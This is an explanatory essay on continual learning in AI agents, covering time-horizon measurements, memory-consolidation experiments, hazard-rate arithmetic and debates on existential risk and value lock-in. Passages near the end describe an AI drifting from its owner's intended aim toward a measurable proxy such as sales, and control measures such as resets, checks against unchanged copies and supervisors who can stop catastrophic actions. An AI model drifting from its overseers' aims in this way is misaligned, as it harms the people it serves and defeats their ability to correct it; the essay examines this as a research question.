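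According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. In February 2026 the estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and about one hour. A month later METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had modestly inflated recent 50% horizons, and lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Its task set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), contained only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

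For someone who wants almost no mistakes, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one, though it still allows one failure in five. In the February figures, the tasks Opus 4.6 completed 80% of the time were about 14 times shorter than those it completed 50% of the time. If the same curve continued, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds.

That last figure could be far off, because the curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time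 horizon trend*, examined another weakness, uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. So the improvement is real, although nobody knows exactly how reliable any one model is.

It is less certain whether this progress carries over to ordinary work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error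 on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this is harder where success is vague or slow to appear. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's own figures for real research work show the same weakness. The length of task that its systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

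A developer and its series of models might together count as one persistent learner, much as the airline industry learns although individual aircraft don't. AI is already doing more of that learning. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still control the process. But a new model doesn't automatically know what its predecessor learned from users. If the old model learned that the back oven in one bakery runs hot, someone has to pass that information to the new model.

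### Why released models stop learning

A model's knowledge is in its weights, and developers normally freeze these before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives one good reason for this. If a model updated its weights after every conversation, malicious users could teach it to behave badly, and even well-meaning users might gradually make it forget its original training.

This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have known about it since the 1980s. Suppose a neural network has learned to make sourdough and then trains only on cakes. After each example, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on that cake. Many of the same weights also affect how the network handles sourdough, but there are no sourdough examples to push them back. After enough cakes, the network may have lost most of what it had learned about sourdough.

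Developers can prevent much of this by mixing old examples with the new ones. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works well for small corrections but poorly for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. It got 89 per cent right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler linear model. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything, and its weights had grown large. When the researchers kept resetting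 a small number of little-used units to random values, the network went on learning well. But their networks were tiny compared with today's language models, so resetting units may not be enough for those.

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Google has published two designs that are steps toward continual learning. In Titans, a small module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning is inspired by how different parts of the brain work together.

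These designs have not yet solved the problem. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or running programs. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, October 2026) still states that an agent that recovers from a mistake is just as likely to make it again in a new session. Products have mostly used notes as a substitute. Claude, for instance, stores information from earlier chats in a database and looks it up when needed, without changing its weights.

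### Notes that get worse

Notes avoid catastrophic forgetting because writing a new one doesn't alter the model. But an agent's records of everything it has done soon become too long to read, so many systems have a language model rewrite them as short general lessons, a process called consolidation. For example, the bakery's AI could replace its records of 200 hot mornings with the rule "shorten the rise when the dough is warm".

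Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested agents that repeatedly revise their lessons as they gain experience. The lessons helped at first and later did harm. In a simulated online shop, an agent with lessons from 8 earlier examples succeeded on 64 per cent of new tasks. With lessons from 128 examples, it succeeded on 20 per cent, the same as with no memory.

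One test used 19 puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. It then wrote and revised lessons from the same puzzles, one at a time, with the correct solutions in front of it. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. The puzzles were the same and the solutions it learned from were correct, so the decline must have come from how it wrote its lessons.

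Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the fall, because GPT-5.4 kept solving all 19 puzzles, even after 50 rounds, when it wrote its lessons from all of them together. Some fall was likely anyway, since the puzzles were chosen because the model had just solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. On average, it solved 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after going through them once and writing lessons, and 38.5 per cent after going through them ten times. By then, it failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs. The choice of puzzles might explain the small first drop but can't explain the larger drop that followed.

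A capable agent might do better if it could decide what to keep in its notes. In another test, a coding agent could read, revise and delete its notes as it worked through a series of puzzles. The table shows its results with four models.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
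| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, although Zhang and colleagues say that every model fell back to its no-memory score or below it. The falls also look slightly worse than they were, because the best score in a series is partly luck. If each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in some of their other tests, GPT-5.5's gain at its peak was one puzzle. Even so, all four models did worse at the end than they had done earlier with less experience, whereas the learning argument depends on scores rising with experience.

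### How rewriting does the damage

If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of making a given lesson wrong, the lesson has a 37 per cent chance of still being right after 100 rewrites, and about a 4 in 100,000 chance after 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues found several ways lessons go wrong. The agent may combine records of tasks that have little in common. It may drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, so advice about moving an object hinders the agent when the object has to be cleaned first. If it keeps seeing the same few puzzles, its lessons may fit those puzzles so closely that they fail on simple variations, like the bakery's "14 July" rule. In the simulated shop, one bad lesson led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying anything, and it did better after the researchers removed that lesson.

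Researchers tested which part of the process did the most harm by giving GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles but changing what it could do to its notes.

| What the agent did with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons while reading the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
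| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that showing the agent its old lessons did more harm. Banning both rewriting and deleting gained only about seven points, while also hiding the old lessons from the agent as it wrote new ones gained another 20. An early misunderstanding seems to have influenced everything the agent wrote afterwards. A gap between 70.0 and 76.6 per cent remained even when the agent never saw or changed an old lesson, so some useful information was lost when it first summarised a record.

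Raw records also did well in a simulated household, where GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks without memory and 90 per cent when it could read full records of earlier tasks. Written lessons helped less, raising the success rate to between 58 and 85 per cent, depending on the method used to write them. Agents that could choose between keeping records and consolidating them mostly kept the records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate.

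To test whether the notes had become too long for the agent to read, the researchers padded its instructions to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments), which changed its accuracy by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, but did so by telling the agent to distrust its memory.

A bakery chain's AI would eventually have too many raw records to read before each decision, and a record of one hot morning doesn't explain why the bread collapsed. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will need general lessons at some point. They recommend writing these lessons less often and keeping the original records, so an agent can go back to the evidence when a lesson turns out to be wrong.

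### Mistakes that survive deletion

Going back to the evidence may not be enough if the agent's mistakes have shaped it. Suppose the bakery's AI wrongly blames the yeast for collapsed loaves and orders fresh yeast each time. The kitchen usually cools down before the next batch, so the AI's records show fresh yeast followed by good bread. If someone deletes the rule about yeast, the AI may read those records and write the same rule again.

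Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose that an agent should keep its records but write fresh lessons for each task and discard those lessons afterwards. They tested this approach with three models on simulated household tasks, shopping and school science. After ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, each agent attempted tasks it had not practised.

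| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons | 49% |
| Records and lessons | 49% |
| Records | 54% |
| Records, with temporary lessons for each task | 60% |

The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results. The researchers compared seven ways of using experience with a basic agent that had no memory, across nine combinations of model and task. The agent with experience did better in 58 of the 63 comparisons. The results support the narrower claim that storing lessons permanently can waste some of the benefit. In four direct comparisons, discarding lessons after use raised the success rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. In the worst case, an agent that stored its lessons succeeded on 26.7 per cent of household tasks, slightly less than the agent with no memory.

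The evidence that one bad lesson leads to another is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they used it. In most of the settings they examined, new lessons were more likely to be suspect if they were drawn from records of tasks where agents had used a suspect lesson. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents do badly on them whatever lessons they use. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they don't claim to have shown that one bad lesson caused another.

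They also directly measured how much harm wrong lessons do. On 30 tasks in a set of simulated apps, an agent succeeded 23 per cent of the time without lessons, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with deliberately incorrect ones. Correct lessons therefore raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, while incorrect ones lowered it by only 3. This mildly supports the optimistic view, but 30 tasks are too few to settle the question.

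### The same failures again

An AI system can also store a lesson and still repeat much the same mistake. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through 500 financial calculation tasks while it added lessons to its notes. It failed on 142 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81 per cent) resembled at least one later failure. Seventeen resembled at least 20 later ones.

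In this run, writing down a lesson after each failure didn't stop similar failures from recurring. That doesn't mean 81 per cent of the lessons failed, because the researchers used a program to compare written descriptions of the errors, and two failures with similar descriptions may need different lessons. The comparison also didn't include an agent without notes, which might have failed in these ways even more often.

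In another test by the same researchers, an agent labelled financial data and could add lessons but never change or remove them. Its accuracy peaked at 56.95 per cent after 150 training steps and fell to 6.85 per cent after 1,000, when it had 919 lessons. Most of the drop came from unusable answers. In at least nine out of ten cases at the end, the agent either gave no readable answer or did not give the four labels requested. It may still have had much of the information it needed to label the data correctly.

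This result seems to conflict with the experiments on GPT-5.4, in which adding lessons worked better than rewriting them. Nguyen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and let their agent revise, merge and delete lessons. They also gave it records of earlier failures that an outside check had confirmed. Together, these changes raised its accuracy on the financial calculations from 70.0 to 80.5 per cent. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't settle when an agent should rewrite a lesson. Both support the view that an agent needs a way to remove bad lessons and should keep reliable records of what happened.

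### Lessons that last

Kansal and colleagues tried storing lessons in extra weights, leaving the original model unchanged. When an agent fails at a task, their system, Self-Direction, has it review what it did and write up to 24 short practice examples of what it should have done. A training program then uses these examples to make a small LoRA adapter, which contains about 0.02 per cent as many weights as the model. The agent tries again with the adapter switched on, and can reuse it later for a similar task. Since each lesson has its own adapter, learning a new lesson can't overwrite an earlier one.

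On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require tools such as web search, an agent limited to three adapters raised its success rate from 36.4 to 52.7 per cent. The higher figure includes second attempts at questions the agent knew it had got wrong, and trying again helps even if the agent has learned nothing. In a related test without the limit on adapters, Self-Direction raised the success rate by 17.0 percentage points, but giving the original agent three attempts raised it by 10.9.

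A fairer test of learning is whether lessons from one set of questions help with another, and in this case they did. The agent made 28 adapters from its failures on easier questions, then used them on 86 harder ones it had not seen. It answered 44 correctly, compared with 35 on its first attempts and about 37 when it had two attempts without any lessons.

They were much less successful at preventing a mistake from ever happening again. Kansal and colleagues took 185 earlier mistakes from three sets of tasks and gave the agent each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. With Self-Direction, the agent succeeded all three times on 18.9 per cent of the tasks, about double the 9.7 per cent it managed by simply retrying. It still failed at least once on more than four-fifths of them.

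In *EmbodiedCLBench*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from a small amount of practice. Their agents first did simple jobs in a simulated home, such as putting a cup on a table, then attempted longer jobs that combined several such actions. Without practice, the agents completed an average of 8 per cent of the longer jobs. After practising two related simple jobs, they completed 35 per cent if they could read their full records, and 30 per cent if they had only their own summary.

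Most of this gain came from the first practice job. In tests with one model, a single job raised the success rate from 8–10 per cent to 28–40 per cent, but practising on up to six brought no consistent further improvement. Practice also made the agents much less likely to choose actions that the simulation didn't allow, so the first job may have taught them mainly how the simulation worked, which they needed to learn only once. The researchers also chose practice jobs related to each test, so the agents didn't face the harder problem of finding the relevant experience among thousands of records.

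### Which of these faults can engineers fix?

Several of these faults look like engineering problems, because researchers have already found ways to reduce them. Separate adapters prevent a new lesson from overwriting an old one, and resetting unused units kept small networks able to learn. Keeping raw records avoided much of the harm from consolidation. Forgetting the required form of its answers after reading 919 lessons is a serious fault in an agent, but it does not seem fundamental.

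The damage from rewriting does matter for the theory, though. The halving algorithm never crosses off the right rule, and the bakery's learning loop could fail and try again later because a failed attempt did no harm. GPT-5.4, by contrast, began with no mistakes on its 19 puzzles and made nine after learning. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on software failures allows for corrections that introduce new faults, but only if each correction introduces fewer than one new fault on average. A persistent learner that damages its notes faster than it improves them would get worse the longer it ran.

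An AI with good records can guard against this simply by testing each new set of lessons on old cases and rejecting the set if the results are worse. This check would have caught GPT-5.4's decline on the 19 puzzles, but it would miss a lesson that works on every recorded case and fails on the next one.

The problem of finding the right lesson also seems unlikely to disappear completely. Kansal and colleagues found that their agent performed worse with an unsuitable adapter switched on than with none. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent succeeded on 86.0 per cent of household tasks when it could consult one earlier record, 96.0 per cent with five and 91.3 per cent with ten. An agent may miss the record it needs if it consults too few, and may be misled by some of them if it consults too many. This resembles the trade-off Sandberg described, which better search would ease but not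 remove.

Summaries are also limited, because even a perfect summarizer would sometimes discard something useful. This loss is the informational error in Kumar and colleagues' analysis.

These experiments also made learning easier than it would be in a real bakery, because the researchers could check whether the agent had succeeded and restart a task after a failure. Self-Direction, for example, can't begin until the agent, a user or a test detects a mistake, so it wouldn't correct slightly salty bread that nobody complains about.

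## Would a falling error rate be enough over very long periods?

An AI can make almost no mistakes and still be very unlikely to last a million years. How long it lasts depends on its hazard rate, which is the chance of an irrecoverable mistake in the next year, given that none has happened yet. If *h*ₜ is the hazard in year *t*, the chance of surviving a run of years is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × (1 − *h*₃) × …

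When the yearly hazards are small, the AI's chance of surviving is close to *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of those hazards. The AI has a chance of surviving forever only if that sum has a limit. As with total errors, it isn't enough for the hazard to fall to zero, because a hazard of 1/*t* does so and its sum still grows without limit.

The table compares four cases. Where the hazard depends on *t*, the count starts in year 100.

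| Yearly hazard | Hazard in year one million | Chance of surviving a million years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million, every year | 1 in a million | 37% | None |
| 1/*t* | 1 in a million | 0.01% | None |
| 1/*t*² | 1 in a trillion | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1%, halved each century | Practically zero | 82% | 82% |

In year one million, an AI with the constant hazard and an AI with the 1/*t* hazard face the same risk, but the one with the constant hazard is about 3,700 times as likely to have survived that long. The 1/*t* hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, and 99 out of 100 AIs with that hazard would be gone by year 10,000. The hazard in the bottom row starts at a thousand times the constant one, but it falls so fast that the total risk from all the centuries after the first is no greater than the risk from the first.

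### Which pattern would learning produce?

If we assume that a fixed share of mistakes is fatal, we can use the learning curves for unfamiliar situations to estimate roughly whether a falling error rate would be enough. Suppose a bakery chain's AI makes a million decisions a day, and one in 100 million of its mistakes destroys the chain.

If there are only 10,000 kinds of mistake and the AI makes each one once, the total hazard is 1 in 10,000, so the chain has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If there are infinitely many kinds and their frequencies fall in proportion to 1/*i*², the chain's chance of surviving is about 77 per cent over a million years but only 7 per cent over a hundred million. If new kinds keep arriving, so that the AI continues to make 100 mistakes a year, the hazard settles at one in a million, as in the top row of the table.

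The total number of mistakes can also grow without limit, but so slowly that it is harmless in practice. If each kind of mistake is half as common as the one before, the AI never stops making new mistakes, but the number of decisions it would need to make 100 million of them is 30 million digits long.

It is therefore plausible that learning lowers the hazard, and in some worlds lowers it fast enough, but neither is certain. The curves describe mistakes that the AI survives and corrects, and it can't learn from a fatal one. Its hazard falls only if theory, precautions or lessons from smaller mistakes also help prevent fatal ones. The share of mistakes that are fatal could also rise, for example if an AI that has mastered baking bread starts running chemical plants. Some hazards, such as asteroids, don't depend on the AI's mistakes at all.

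A record without failures can't show which pattern holds. Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a system that has run for *n* years without failure only about an even chance of running for *n* more, and a hazard of 1/*t* gives the same odds. The record alone therefore supports nothing better than the second row of the table, however long it gets. Expecting a hazard like 1/*t*² requires some other reason, such as a proof or an understanding of what could go wrong.

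### Can humanity become permanently safe?

Philosophers have debated similar calculations for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. According to the online essay *What is existential security*, which quotes the book at length, Ord considers zero risk impossible and asks instead for a "risk budget" covering the whole future, which each generation must use sparingly.

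If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a century, Ord says, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. According to the essay, a constant risk is also acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. For example, at 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1 per cent.

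Ord thinks a continual fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Institutions that manage risk, and a better understanding of it, would protect many later centuries as well as the present one. Humanity might also reach a technological ceiling, after which no new dangers would arise.

But the starting point matters a great deal. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk per century started there and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 17 per cent. If the risk halved each century, the chance would be about 70 per cent.

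Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, questions whether such a fall is likely. He mainly argues against the belief that high risk makes reducing it astronomically valuable. Suppose every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, or four if *r* is 20 per cent. Eliminating this century's risk would add one century, because the survivors would face the same risk again in the next.

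The result changes if humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a few centuries and then drops. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during the danger and 0.01 per cent a century afterwards. He calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. Reducing today's risk makes sense for the first person but hardly helps the second.

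A drop in risk from 20 to 0.01 per cent is 2,000-fold, and Thorstad finds no good argument that it will happen. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful. He examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway.

Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk so much. China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a government uniting all countries would look after less than seven times as many people as either government does now. It might take existential risk more seriously than they do, but not thousands of times more seriously.

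Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. In his economic model, if society allocates its resources optimally and certain other conditions hold, risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero, which would keep the sum of hazards finite. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technology. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety when others share the benefit. And safety research can create new risks, since a device for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

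The remaining hope is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect people from a hostile superintelligence able to take over the Earth.

His criticism shows that the drop needs an explanation, not that it is unlikely. If survival counts as evidence, as Thomas argued about volcanoes, the risk must have changed at least once already. Humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 10¹⁹³. A risk that has risen steeply could fall again, although the past record doesn't show that it will.

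The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Shulman's more confident view that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will make it immune to natural disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect such immunity in a civilisation run by AI. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust settled. Ord's estimate of natural risk works out to about one in a million a year, the same as the constant hazard in the table, so removing that risk would matter over a million years.

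Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example through a single AI-run body that manages risk. This possibility is the most relevant to an AI that keeps learning from its mistakes. Such a body might lower the risk from pandemics and wars, but everyone would depend on its judgement, and its own fatal mistakes would add to the total risk.

### Copies that vote and copies that agree

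A body like that could have several AIs judge each important decision and follow the majority. As with copies of stored data, if three AIs each err 1 per cent of the time and do so independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if the AIs are identical copies and their errors all come from the same flaw, they fail on the same cases, and the vote is still wrong 1 per cent of the time.

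Real copies would probably fall in between. Suppose each errs 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those errors come from a flaw that all the copies share. A majority vote among three copies will be wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. With a thousand copies, the vote will still be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, because adding copies doesn't correct the errors from the shared flaw.

*AGI and Lock-in* recommends giving the voters slightly different backgrounds and proposes the vote as a remedy for effectively random changes. But a persuasive wrong argument may mislead every copy that hears it, much as an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building.

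The copies become more alike when they share what they learn. Suppose a chain has 10,000 bakeries, and one lesson in 1,000 is wrong in a way that eventually ruins any bakery that follows it. If each bakery works out its own lesson, about ten will fail. If one bakery works out the lesson and the rest copy it, usually none will fail, but once in 1,000 times they all will. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but sharing the lesson makes it far more likely that the whole chain fails.

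The chain could try each lesson in a few shops first, but the other shops would keep making the old mistake in the meantime. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution take a similar precaution with AIs by giving important new information to a few copies first and checking whether it changes their goals.

### When learning changes the aim

Running indefinitely doesn't keep a system's aims fixed. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly.

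Suppose a bakery's owner wants an AI to choose recipes for bread that people enjoy and that is good for them. The AI can measure sales every day, but it rarely learns anything about customers' health. It finds that adding a little sugar increases sales, and later that adding a little more increases them again. After a thousand such lessons, each correct about sales, it may be aiming only at sales. This is value drift, an unintended change in what a system aims at. The learning loop won't correct the drift, because the AI now judges its mistakes by its new aim, and its error rate by that standard may still be falling.

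Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think designers might be able to separate an AI's goals from the rest of its thinking, so that learning new facts doesn't change the goals. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if AIs do the same, experience could shift their values too. Goals also rely on concepts whose meaning can change. For example, if an AI's goal is to please customers, and shopping programs start placing most of the orders, the AI has to decide whether a program is a customer.

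They propose several remedies, and each one limits what the system can learn.

The simplest safeguard against drift is to return an AI to an earlier state that has passed thorough tests. An AI that is reset every Sunday can drift for only a week, but it also loses useful lessons, such as that the back oven runs hot. It could keep those lessons in a file, but a fresh copy that reads the whole file may drift the same way. For work that needs long experience, the paper suggests supervisors with less experience of the job, who couldn't judge every action but could stop catastrophic ones.

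Another remedy is to consult unchanged copies of the original AI. When an important or unfamiliar decision comes up, the institution starts several copies and tells them only what they need to know. It gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders and lets them discuss the question. If their answers depend on the order, something has gone wrong. Another warning sign is a copy that hears a fair summary of the experienced AI's reasoning and is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the original never wanted broken.

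This check can flag moral progress as drift. A copy made by slave owners in 1800 might have judged that abolition violated their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the goal, and that their methods could block changes that most people would welcome.

An institution can also avoid unsettling inputs. If an argument keeps causing trouble, simpler AIs can learn to recognise it and keep it away from the others. An institution that was afraid enough of drift could halt philosophy altogether. Its values might then stay stable even if reflection would show them to be incoherent, because the institution would never examine them.

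The most extreme remedy is to halt technological and social change as well. A society that doesn't change needs little continual learning, so halting change would remove the main cause of drift. It would also stop most new kinds of mistakes from appearing, but the society would give up every later discovery.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judge it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the institution's ability to store information or defend itself, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They add that constantly resetting AIs might seriously wrong them if the AIs have morally important experiences.

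"More likely than not" still allows a considerable chance of failure, and even a small yearly risk would add up. If undetected drift has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, the original aims have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million.

Rivals can force change even on a society that can reset itself. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, imagines a virtual society that automatically resets whenever anything important changes. He thinks technology could remove most causes of change, including death and natural disasters, but that competition between societies is the most likely to remain, because a society with complete control over itself can still be attacked. Competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space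 proved easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

### Do old minds grow rigid?

A learner might keep its aims and still become worse at pursuing them. In *More than death fear decay*, Hanson argues that most complex systems decay as they adapt. Software becomes harder to modify, successful firms struggle to change their products, and people get worse at solving unfamiliar problems as they age. Machine learning systems trained in one field are usually harder to train in a very different one, which resembles the loss of plasticity in experiments on neural networks. Hanson therefore doubts that a mind could keep improving itself forever. He imagines a future that runs on computer copies of human brains, and he expects each copy to become fragile after a few centuries of experience and need replacing with a new scan of a young person.

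If he is right, the hazard rate could start rising again. The AI would mishandle a growing share of new situations, even if they arrived no faster than before.

Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, disagrees. He points to the Linux operating system, whose core then had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers. Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer, and he estimates that it has become thousands of times more flexible. Its programmers divide it into modules, so someone fixing the sound doesn't have to understand the rest, and they test it extensively to catch changes that break something. He argues that if updates damaged software, heavily updated programs would age faster than neglected ones, but he believes the opposite is true. He expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things, although he concedes that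 faults in one layer of a system can cause unexpected results in the layers built on it.

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson answers by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest. An architecture becomes harder to change as it holds more content. On this view, Linux has lasted because its basic design suits a stable problem. When a problem needs a different design, programmers usually have to start again. Hanson thinks this happens far too often to be explained by young programmers' preference for writing new code. He still defended the idea in the 2025 podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*.

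Neither Lemire nor Hanson measures how fast software ages. Lemire's examples are also well-known projects that survived, and abandoned ones might have aged differently. But the two disagree less than it seems, because Lemire's modules are what Hanson calls content. A bakery's AI could probably add recipes for centuries without growing rigid, but it would have more trouble adapting if people stopped eating bread.

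Hanson accepts one clear exception, species that can live in many environments. They have gone on adapting for millions of years without losing the ability to adapt, even though every individual ages. He thinks that evolution probably has no easy way to preserve this ability, and that the surviving species have kept it by bearing a heavy burden, while those that didn't bear it died out. A persistent learner could copy this arrangement by keeping its records and tests and periodically replacing the mind that uses them. Each new mind would have to learn from the records, so anything the old mind knew but had never written down would be lost.

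### Aims that were wrong from the start

Every safeguard against drift compares the system with its original aims, so if those aims were mistaken, the safeguards preserve the mistake. If a bakery owner cared only about sales from the beginning, the bakery's AI would pass every test of loyalty to that aim while it learned to sell bread that made people ill. Its error rate, measured by sales, could keep falling while it did more harm.

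Making the wrong aims permanent would be an irrecoverable mistake, so it has a hazard rate too. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of this happening within 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that wants to keep its options open has to avoid permanence every year, while one that wants permanence may need only a few years in power.

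The people who manage it may not have the best values. The blog essay *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) observes that most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

MacAskill's answer is a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then spends centuries debating what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. Ord also puts safety before reflection. The order matters because risk accumulates during the debate. Over 1,000 years, an annual risk of one in a million would add up to about a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a risk of one in six per century would add up to about 84 per cent.

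Hanson objects that any power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could also make its own values permanent. He doubts that expert debate has changed values much in the past, though he concedes that more of it probably wouldn't hurt. MacAskill recognises part of the problem and calls it the lock-in paradox, since people would have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent.

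Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a compromise in which an institution resists all change except through a few processes its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also think that institutions willing to pursue philosophy might eventually reach similar conclusions from very different starting points. A mistaken starting point would then matter much less, as long as the institution kept inquiring. But an approved process can also lead to the wrong aims, as it might if the bakery let its customers vote on the AI's aims and they chose more sugar.
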